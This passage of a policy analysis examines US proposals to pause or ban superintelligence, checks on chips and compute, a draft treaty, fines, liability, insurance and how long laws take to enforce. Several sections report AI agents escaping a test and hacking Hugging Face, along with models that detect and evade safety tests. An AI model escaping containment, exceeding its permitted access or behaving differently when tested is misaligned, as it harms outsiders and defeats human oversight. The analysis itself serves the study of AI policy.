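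The ban on fine-tuning would apparently also stop developers from retraining a released model to fix a safety flaw, and alignment researchers from running many useful experiments on the strongest models. An exemption for safety fixes and approved research would help if inspectors could see the work.

### Khanna's bill and the campaign for a freeze

Representative Ro Khanna is planning a narrower halt. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), his Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Other training could continue under a licence from the agency, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it.

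Khanna said he had consulted safety nonprofits, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead of taking requests from AI executives. His bill targets the process most likely to move too fast for every other safeguard. But it is hard to say when that process begins, because AI already does much of this work under human supervision. If the law banned only unsupervised work, a company might comply by paying someone to approve each step without reading it. Inspectors can count training operations more easily than they can tell how carefully someone reviewed the work.

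Outside Congress, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people across the United States to walk out on October 20 under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its partners included Public Citizen, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Irreplaceable also campaigns on jobs, children's safety and electricity bills, but one of its main aims is to prevent the development of AI that poses existential risks.

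The campaign compares itself to the nuclear freeze movement, which drew about a million people to New York's Central Park in June 1982. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because neither superpower adopted the freeze, and the first treaty to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles came five years after the rally. The nuclear campaigners also had the advantage that warheads and missiles are easier to count than dangerous AI capabilities.

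People inside the industry have mostly asked for less than a pause or a ban. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The letter did not yet call for a slowdown. Obsolete's *We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence* welcomed the letter but called a pause button "wholly inadequate", because the industry's goal of replacing human labour was itself the problem.

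A few employees support the Sanders-Casar bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it, arguing that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### Stopping without judging each model

The best argument for a halt is that a pause on training above 10²⁵ operations requires only that someone count the operations. Audits, approvals and emergency orders all require someone to recognise a dangerous model, which is difficult because safety tests are unreliable when models can detect them.

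Suppose one in ten new frontier models is dangerous, and testers catch 70% of the dangerous ones. Each new model then has a 3% chance of being dangerous and passing. After ten models, there is a 26% chance that at least one dangerous model has passed. Tests that caught 90% would reduce this to about 10%, and a halt that companies obeyed would prevent all ten models.

However, somebody still has to choose the threshold, and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations might be dangerous too. Companies could also keep running the models they had already released.

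The larger difficulty comes when the pause ends, because officials would then have to judge whether new models were safe enough, which they could not do at the start. A pause therefore helps only if people learn something during it or use the time to strengthen defences. This is plausible, since researchers could study existing models, companies could fix their security, and evaluators could train staff. But Congress would have to fund some of this work, because a company with no new product to sell might cut its safety team along with other staff.

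A permanent ban avoids the problem because nobody ever has to make that judgment. But it assumes either that superintelligence will never be worth the risk or that a future Congress will repeal the ban if superintelligence becomes safe. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt supports a coalition that would instead prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. That rule seems better, although scientists might never agree.

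### Lost benefits

In a statement on the Sanders-Casar proposal, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI a "profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replied that the bill would not pause all AI and that he too hoped for medical breakthroughs.

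The losses could still be very large. About 60 million people die each year. If a one-year pause delayed medicines that would prevent 1% of those deaths, about 600,000 more people would die. By comparison, reducing the chance of human extinction by one in 10,000 would save about 800,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations.

A year's pause would be worth even very large delays to medicine if it cut the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, but not if it merely postponed the same risk. The disagreement over which would happen is mostly about what people would achieve during the pause, and nobody has good evidence on that.

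A permanent ban is harder to justify than a pause, because people would continue to miss out on benefits after the safety research was finished. But much of that benefit might be achievable without superintelligence. Specialised systems for drug design or weather forecasting could stay below the ban's threshold, and hospitals have barely begun to use the models that already exist.

### A burst of progress after the pause

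During a pause, companies could still buy chips, write new algorithms and test them in small experiments, then use everything at once when the pause ended.

Suppose that during a two-year pause, companies' computing power doubles each year, and training efficiency also doubles each year instead of improving sixfold, because nobody can run large experiments. The first training run after the pause could be equivalent to one with 16 times the compute of the last run before it. Without the pause, total progress would have been greater, but spread across a series of models that outsiders could examine one by one.

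Supporters of a halt can answer this by proposing to end it gradually. Regulators could let the first new models use only slightly more compute than the old ones, then raise the limit every few months if evaluators found no serious problem. They would have to lower the limit to offset gains in training efficiency, or a company could make a large jump in capability without using more compute.

Congress could also limit the supply of computing power. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI's dangers. The halt would be simple to enforce because construction sites are easy to see. But it would also delay data centres meant for harmless uses, and a company could still train a dangerous model in an existing one.

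### Would China overtake the United States?

At the United Nations in September, President Trump put the main objection to a pause simply: "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call reported. The time an American pause could last before China caught up depends on the American lead and on how fast Chinese companies progress:

months until China catches up = American lead in months ÷ Chinese speed

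A speed of 1 means Chinese companies keep their present pace. If they are 6.5 months behind, the midpoint of ChinaTalk's estimate, they would catch up in 6.5 months at that pace, 13 months at half of it and 26 months at a quarter.

Chinese companies would probably slow down, because a complete halt would leave them no new American models to learn from. They also have much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, but it fits Parrack's estimate of a ninefold gap between the two countries.

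A country with a ninth of America's computing power can still train a very large model if it concentrates its chips on one training run. The shortage mostly reduces how many experiments its researchers can do and how many AI agents they can use.

Export controls could slow China further. Since November 19, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres, many of them outside China, without having to import them. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. That is roughly the half-speed case, but it is one company's forecast, made when the rule had only just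 taken effect.

So the United States could probably pause alone for six months without losing its lead, and perhaps for a year if the controls worked. The argument is much weaker for a permanent ban, because China would have many years to build its own chip industry.

#### Would China agree to stop?

China's own rules would not stop it from training a dangerous model. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require many providers of public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and are meant in large part to control the chatbots' output. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. A government-backed safety framework from 2025 lists loss of control among AI's risks, but it isn't binding.

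China has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, but it does not appear to have offered to stop training large models if American companies stopped too. The American position gives it little reason to do so. Trump told the UN that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The one practical step so far has been a US-China hotline for AI incidents, in September 2026. A hotline could help if a group of agents escaped and attacked networks in both countries, because officials could explain what had happened before either side blamed the other. But it doesn't limit what anyone builds, and officials can pass on only what their own companies have noticed and told them. Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and took another nine years to agree on limits for their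 strategic missiles.

Hunt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, argues that even the leading military powers have an interest in an agreement, because a country could lose control of the systems it was racing to build. This is convincing for accidents, since an American model that escaped could harm Americans as badly as a Chinese one. It is less convincing for deliberate use, because a government that expected a rival to use superintelligence against it might accept a high risk of an accident to build it first. How someone weighs these two dangers largely determines whether they would support a long American pause without China.

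A company facing a ban in one country might train in another, so other countries' laws matter too. British lawmakers have pushed for a ban of their own, and the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators elsewhere, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Sanders-Casar bill would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy. The US government could also license chip exports only to countries that enforced the same pause.

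### How inspectors could check a halt

Neither country would rely on the other's word, and American regulators would need to check their own companies as well. Inspectors would look mainly for chips and electricity. The table shows roughly how much of each a 90-day training run requires, assuming the H100 performance given earlier and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

| Operations | Chips | Power |
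|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²³ | 32 | 45 kilowatts |

The largest run in the table uses as much electricity as more than 35,000 American homes, while the smallest uses about as much as 40 homes. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a capability that takes 45 megawatts to produce today will take 7.5 megawatts next year and about 0.2 megawatts in three years. This drop in power use affects each method of checking differently.

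**Power use and data centres.** Satellite images can show large buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know who their biggest customers are. This information would probably reveal a secret 45-megawatt site, but it would be nearly useless for finding a 0.2-megawatt one, which could fit inside an ordinary office building. Power records also can't show what the chips are doing, and data centres would stay busy under the Sanders-Casar pause because companies could keep serving customers with released models.

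Only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, so a government could require them to keep a register of each chip's serial number, buyer and location. Buyers would report any resale, and inspectors would check samples. This would keep working for longer than monitoring power use, because even an efficient training run needs some chips. But the register would have to cover smaller and smaller buyers, and regulators would need to find chips already sold or smuggled. The register would include chips that China made for itself only if China cooperated.

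**Inspections.** Inspectors could visit a registered site, count the chips and compare them with the records. To check what the chips had been used for, they could ask the company for copies of a model saved at different points in its training, then repeat a short stretch of that training and see whether the results matched. Reinforcement learning makes this check harder because a model practising tasks spends much of its time producing text, just as it does when answering customers, so the two can look similar from outside. Falling costs would also give inspectors many more sites to visit.

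A cheater could try to divide one training run among many small sites. Moving data between them would slow the run, but companies have been getting better at training across distant data centres. Inspectors would therefore need informants as well as technical monitoring. A training run of 10²⁵ operations involves engineers, chip suppliers and electricians, and a reward for reporting secret projects might lead one of them to reveal a project that satellites had missed.

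### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that uses most of these methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at MIRI, which has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would stop dangerous advances in AI but keep current, safe uses available.

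Treaty members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold, and would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered sites that inspectors could monitor. At the performance used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. An unregistered group of that size could reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so the treaty would leave small projects mostly unmonitored.

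More efficient training would undermine these limits. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train could be trained within the treaty's limit in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or the treaty harder to verify. A long halt probably requires such a ban, but it is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. A researcher can develop a better algorithm on a laptop, and governments would have to decide which mathematics and computer science people could publish. AI models that do research would make enforcement even harder, because a banned project might need very few people.

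The treaty also can't recall the capable open-weight models that companies have already released. Thousands of people have copies, and they could build more dangerous systems by combining these models with new tools, without a large training run.

Finally, inspectors would need access to sites that both governments want to keep secret, including military data centres. Each side might suspect the other's inspectors of stealing technology. Specialised equipment could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a site had exceeded the limit, but engineers would first have to build and test it, and both countries would have to trust it. In their July letter, AI employees asked for government help with this kind of work. Congress could fund it without deciding whether to pause anything. Even a short American pause would be easier to enforce if the registers already existed.

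## Would fines and liability make developers careful enough?

Audits, waiting periods and training limits require officials to decide what developers must do. Liability leaves that decision to developers and makes them pay if someone gets hurt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents.

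A company that cared only about money would take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of an accident × chance of having to pay × amount it would pay

Suppose a $60 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents $100 million in expected harm, so it is worth having. But if the company expects to escape payment half the time, the safeguard saves it only $50 million in expected liability, so the company loses money by adding it. Most developers also care about their reputations and about not killing people, and this calculation covers only the incentive the law adds to those motives.

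### How large the fines are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The table compares the maximum fines with that daily figure.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Compared with Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 8 to 23 minutes |
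| FRONTIER Act, most duties | $1 million per violation per day | 0.5% of each day's revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days of the previous year's revenue |

For a big company with steady revenue, the EU fine is much larger than the fine for breaking most FRONTIER Act duties. At $1 million a day, a single violation of the Act that lasted a year would cost at most $365 million, or about two days of Anthropic's revenue. Defying an emergency order for a year could cost ten times as much, or about 20 days of revenue. The EU bases its fine on turnover from the previous financial year, so the fine is smaller relative to current revenue for companies that are growing quickly, such as Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold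 in a year.

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Filing an incident report costs very little, so $1 million a day is probably enough to make a company file one. It may not be enough to make a company delay a product. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, releasing it 27 days early would bring in about $500 million, while the fine for one violation over those 27 days would be $27 million. Even if only a quarter of the extra revenue were profit, the profit would exceed the fine. Congress could fix this by setting the maximum fine for missing safeguards as a share of revenue and making companies give up whatever they earned from the violation.

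One advantage of fines over lawsuits is that nobody has to be hurt first. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the US attorney general could seek fines under the FRONTIER Act, and so could state attorneys general who opted in.

### Harms larger than a company can pay

Lawsuits can cost a developer much more than these fines, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion in harm, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $900 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

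The limit affects safety decisions before any accident. Suppose a safeguard would reduce the chance of the trillion-dollar harm from 2% to 1%. It would prevent $10 billion in expected harm but reduce the company's expected liability by at most $1 billion, so a company guided only by liability would not spend $2 billion on it. Larger damages awards would not change that decision, because the company would already lose everything.

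Courts could partly correct this by adding punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, so ordinary compensation would be trivial for OpenAI. But if a court found that a similar failure had carried a one in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, it could add $100 million. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate that chance, though, and an IVO would face the same difficulty under the FRONTIER Act.

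### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence case, a victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused a legally recognized injury. A developer that took every reasonable precaution pays nothing for an accident that still happens. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care can't remove the danger to outsiders.

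Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes, however careful it was. American courts already apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The main difference from negligence is that a strictly liable company has to consider whether to do the dangerous activity at all.

Suppose a cybersecurity test has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage even after every reasonable precaution, for an expected harm of $10 million. Under negligence, a developer would run the test even if it was worth only $2 million to the company. Under strict liability, the developer would either find a safer way to get the results or run the test only if they were worth more than $10 million.

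The case for strict liability is good when a developer's own agents escape or attack someone, because the developer designs the test and is the only party that can call it off. The case is weaker when a customer misuses a model, since the developer would have to pay for crimes it had tried hard to prevent and might withdraw useful products. But ordinary law has a gap in misuse cases too, because a terrorist rarely has enough money to compensate anyone and a court may decide that the terrorist's crime relieves the developer of responsibility. LawAI, a legal research group, published a statement to the Senate warning that existing law would not do enough to deter malicious misuse of AI.

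### Proving what caused the harm

American civil courts usually require a victim to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. A developer could therefore avoid paying damages even when its model made an attack much more likely.

Suppose a group had a 5% chance of succeeding with a biological weapon on its own and an 8% chance with a model's help. If the attack succeeds, the chance that the model made the difference is 37.5%. The victims could lose in court because this is below 50%, even though the model raised the group's chance of success by 60%. If every case were like this, the developer would never pay. A court could make the developer pay 37.5% of the damage, but American courts have done this only in narrow kinds of cases.

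Several companies may also share responsibility for the same harm. One might train the model, another build an agent from it, and a third give the agent access to its systems. The model bill published by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would hold them jointly and severally liable. Victims could collect full damages from any responsible company, even if the others were bankrupt. The companies would divide the cost among themselves according to how much each had contributed to the harm.

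A developer might also argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did. In a paper described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, communication professor Martin Hilbert rejects this argument for known kinds of failure. He traces responsibility through human choices about the model's objective, training, deployment, use and later monitoring. On this view, every public incident report weakens that excuse for the next developer, and after July 2026 no developer could plausibly say that it had never heard of agents escaping from a test.

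The Hugging Face case would be unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI itself traced the attack to its agents. But product liability might not apply. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court let product claims over a chatbot go forward, but Character Technologies had offered its chatbot to the public. OpenAI never released the model responsible for most of the July attack, so a court might not consider it a product.

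### Two bills on rogue agents

The federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. But the law generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agents were doing, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it has separate tests for the two kinds of company:

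- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The second test would probably have applied to OpenAI in July. The company knew that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it, and a court would have had to decide whether the isolation and monitoring were reasonable. The words "had reason to know" also matter, since without them a developer could protect itself by not testing. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

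Trahan released the second proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, as a discussion draft on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties are the right focus for catastrophic risk because, unlike customers, they can't negotiate terms or change suppliers. Hugging Face, for example, had no agreement with OpenAI about the test and no chance to refuse the risk.

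Contracts can still shift the cost away from the company best able to prevent the harm. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A victim could still sue the developer, but a customer that lost a lawsuit might be unable to recover the money from that company. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that pass a frontier developer's liability on to others. The AI LEAD Act, a broader product liability bill that Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in user agreements, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.

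### Criminal charges

The Hawley-Murphy bill also includes criminal liability, and Murphy says it would force the heads of large AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison. Khanna's planned bill would go further by punishing employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

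Prison sentences are one way to address the judgment-proof problem, because executives can't avoid them through bankruptcy or insurance. But prosecutors normally have to prove a particular state of mind, such as intent or recklessness. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that legal experts at a congressional event warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

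Criminal liability could also make people hide mistakes. An engineer who might go to prison over a misconfigured test has a strong reason not to record what happened. That would undermine near-miss reporting of the kind that works in aviation. Congress could reduce this risk by reserving criminal charges for people who defy orders, conceal incidents or knowingly disable safeguards, and by protecting those who promptly report honest errors.

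### Should obeying the rules protect a developer?

Some lawmakers want to protect companies from lawsuits if they follow safety rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would protect developers that publish a model card and key design specifications, but only for professional uses such as medicine and law, according to PYMNTS. Under Amodei's proposal, by contrast, companies would remain liable under ordinary tort law even if they complied with the new safety rules, InfoCom reports.

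A liability shield would give companies certainty and stop juries from deciding, with hindsight, that a precaution the regulator had never mentioned was obviously necessary. But it would be dangerous if the rules were weak, because a developer that knew of a danger its regulator had missed would have no financial reason to fix it. The median safety framework scored only 18% in the 2025 assessment.

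American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. That seems right for AI too, at least while developers write most of their own standards. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so ordinary lawsuits should still be possible.

### When insurers improve safety

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless companies more, inspect them, require particular safeguards or refuse to cover them. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a company takes less care because someone else will pay. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

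Insurance can help most where companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout argues that this is likely in frontier AI because developers race for customers, safety research costs a lot upfront and also benefits competitors, and founders tend to be overconfident. Insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish companies when products hurt them.

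Frontier AI does less well on the conditions that let insurers do the job:

| What an insurer needs | Does frontier AI provide it? |
|---|---|
| Losses it can predict | No. There is no catastrophe on record, and models change within months |
| A view of what the company is doing | Only with access like that of embedded evaluators |
| Staff who can judge the safeguards | Few exist, and auditors want the same people |
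| No pressure to attract customers with lax terms | Not if many insurers compete |

The first problem makes premiums almost arbitrary. For $10 billion of cover, an insurer that estimated the yearly chance of a full loss at 0.1% would need to charge at least $10 million a year, while one that estimated it at 2% would need at least $200 million. Developers would choose the cheaper insurer, whether or not its estimate was right. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers that encouraged superficial compliance or helped clients hide information to avoid liability.

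Trout concludes that a useful insurance market won't develop by itself. He recommends requiring the major developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, ideally from one specialized mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. Each developer would then help pay for its competitors' accidents, which would give it a reason to insist on better safeguards. The mandate would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with the developer. A mutual might still be too lenient with its owners, so the government should approve its safety requirements and see its inspection reports.

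An insurer of this kind would have more reason to be careful than an IVO, because it would lose its own money if it were careless, whereas the FRONTIER Act would protect a careless IVO from almost all lawsuits.

### The nuclear model

The experts in Keith's report discussed mandatory AI insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed American nuclear accidents since 1957. For large reactors, it works in layers:

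1. Each site has $500 million in private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total to about $16 billion.
3. The law caps the industry's liability at that point. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but it hasn't set aside money for it.

The second layer gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. But $16 billion is less than a tenth of the roughly $200 billion that Japan's government expected the Fukushima disaster to cost. An AI pool would have far fewer members, and if five developers each pledged $10 billion, they would cover 5% of a trillion-dollar harm.

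A government guarantee could cover the losses a company couldn't pay, making victims much more likely to be compensated. By itself, though, it wouldn't make developers more careful, because taxpayers would bear those losses. For it to do that, developers would have to pay for the guarantee, at a price that depended on their safeguards.

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, and that it and its insurers would pay the first $100 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would save them $50 million a year in expected losses. If the government also charged the developer an annual fee equal to the expected losses above $100 billion, the safeguard would halve that fee from $900 million to $450 million. The developer would then have reason to spend up to $500 million a year on the safeguard.

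No official could calculate that fee accurately, but a cruder version would still help. The government could set a high standard fee and give discounts for protections that inspectors can test, such as weight security that withstands hired attackers or monitoring that catches planted misbehaviour.

Compulsory insurance would also work like an approval system, since a developer that couldn't persuade anyone to insure a model couldn't legally release it. This would put the burden of proof on the developer without requiring a regulator to judge each model. But insurers might refuse to cover a fairly safe model because they lacked data. Private insurers in the 1950s would not fully cover nuclear reactors, which is one reason Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. An AI law would need to let the government act as the insurer in such cases, with the same power as a private insurer to inspect developers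 and refuse cover.

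## How long does a law take to become an enforced duty?

A fine or an insurance requirement can't influence a developer until the law behind it takes effect. Lawmakers have to draft and pass the law, an agency may then have to write detailed rules, and companies usually get time to prepare. Officials then have to find a violation and prove it.

### California, New York and the EU

| Stage | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
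|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 7, 2025 | March 2025 | April 21, 2021 |
| Passed | September 13, 2025 | June 12, 2025 | March to May 2024 |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025 | June 13, 2024 |
| Detailed guidance | None needed | Amendments in early 2026 | Code of practice, July 10, 2025 |
| First duties | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025 |
| Fines possible | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |
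| Introduction to possible fines | 12 months | 22 months | 63 months |

California was quickest, partly because its law, SB 53, didn't need an agency to write rules first. But SB 53 built on a stricter bill that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report when he added the safety-plan duties to SB 53 in July 2025. Counting from the first bill, California took 23 months.

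New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul took another six months to sign it because she wanted changes, and companies then got a year to prepare. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, so it is too new to show how long an audit duty takes to enforce.

The EU added rules for general-purpose models partway through its five years; the original proposal had none. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, during negotiations, and negotiators didn't agree on the threshold of 10²⁵ operations until December 2023. The code of practice came out three weeks before the duties began. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

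Enforcement adds a further delay, and no statute sets its length. California had announced no penalty after 11 months, and the EU had fined nobody in the four months since it gained the power to do so. The EU's privacy law gives some idea of how long fines may take. It took effect in May 2018, and France's regulator fined Google €50 million eight months later. The largest fine under that law, €1.2 billion against Meta, came in May 2023, almost three years after the investigation began.

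### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it up. The part that became the FRONTIER Act reached the House on July 23 and went to two committees. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped in September for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December.

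This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then has to be reintroduced in the next one. An enactment date of March 1, 2027 is therefore optimistic, but it makes the bill's deadlines easy to work out.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Emergency orders become available, developers must report on new frontier models at release, and limits on state laws begin |
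| August 28, 2027 | The Commerce Department's rules on safety frameworks and IVO licences fall due, along with its channels for incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| February 28, 2028 | The department licenses the first IVO, if this takes six months |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have registered, published a framework and hired a compliance auditor |
| February 28, 2029 | Very large developers must have hired an IVO |
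| August 28, 2029 | The first IVO reports fall due |

The most demanding check in the bill might not produce its first report until two and a half years after enactment. Developers could hire an IVO sooner, but nothing would require them to. The compliance audit might not be much faster, because the bill sets a deadline for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit. The first auditor would also have little to examine if the company had only just published its framework.

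The 180-day deadline for rules is ambitious. The department would have to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and explain its final decisions. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that they had taken about four years on average, and the quickest about a year.

Late rules would not move the deadline for frameworks, which is one year after enactment. They could delay the IVO assessments, whose deadline runs from the first licence. An underfunded or hostile department could therefore postpone those assessments indefinitely by not licensing anyone. If the department issued its licensing rules a year late, the first reports might not arrive until August 2030.

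#### What would start at once

A federal law normally takes effect when the President signs it, unless it sets another date. The section on emergency orders in the U.S. House of Representatives text sets no other date. The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an order, but could appoint that person without waiting for the Senate. The Secretary would need a technical assessment only if the department had already published a method for making one. These two provisions would let the Secretary issue emergency orders in the first weeks after signing.

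The duty to publish a report with each new model would also start immediately, but early reports might contain little about risk. They only need to describe assessments made under a framework, which isn't due for a year. The duty to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about imminent threats to life would start immediately too, but other incident reports would have to wait for the department's channel.

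The limits on state laws would also start at once, which could leave a gap. States could no longer enforce "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as safety plans, audits and incident reports. The word "new" might protect laws already in force, but Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. On that reading, New York's law would apply for only two months, and developers could be free of California's framework duty in March 2027 and have no federal one until March 2028.

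Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. Companies would then face two sets of rules for a while, though the largest ones already comply with California's.

### Laws passed after disasters

Congress has sometimes moved much faster. Four American laws passed after major shocks show how far the speed can vary.

| Law | Event | Event to signature | When the main provisions applied |
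|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 45 days | Most new surveillance powers applied at once |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | 8 months | Chief executives had to certify accounts within a month; audits of internal controls began more than two years later |
| Oil Pollution Act | Exxon Valdez oil spill, March 1989 | 17 months | New tankers needed double hulls straight away; the last old ones had until 2015 |
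| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman Brothers' collapse, September 2008 | 22 months | Gradually, as regulators wrote almost 400 rules |

All four events did enormous harm, but the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody. A near miss probably creates less pressure, so these examples are a better guide to what might happen after an AI catastrophe than to what should have happened by December 2026.

The quickest laws used ideas that officials had already worked out. The Justice Department had wanted many of the Patriot Act's powers for years. In June 2002, a Senate committee approved the accounting reforms that became Sarbanes-Oxley. WorldCom revealed a huge fraud a week later, and the President signed the reforms five weeks after that. A developed bill like the FRONTIER Act could pass soon after a worse incident, even if it had made no progress before.

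The other difference was how much the law left to regulators. The Patriot Act gave powers to agencies that already had staff to use them, and the Oil Pollution Act itself specified which tankers needed double hulls and by when. Dodd-Frank left most of the detail to regulators, who by July 2013 had missed more than 60% of the rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to the law firm Davis Polk. One rule, which makes companies take back executives' bonuses after accounting errors, was not final until October 2022.

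Even after an agency issues a rule, a court or Congress can overturn it. Dodd-Frank also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The SEC issued a rule in 2012, and a court struck it down the next year. Congress cancelled the SEC's second version in 2017, and the agency finished a third in December 2020. AI companies could also challenge the Commerce Department's rules in court.

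#### What speed cost

The House passed the final version of the Patriot Act a day after it was introduced. The government later used one section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorized this. By then, a federal privacy board had looked and found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

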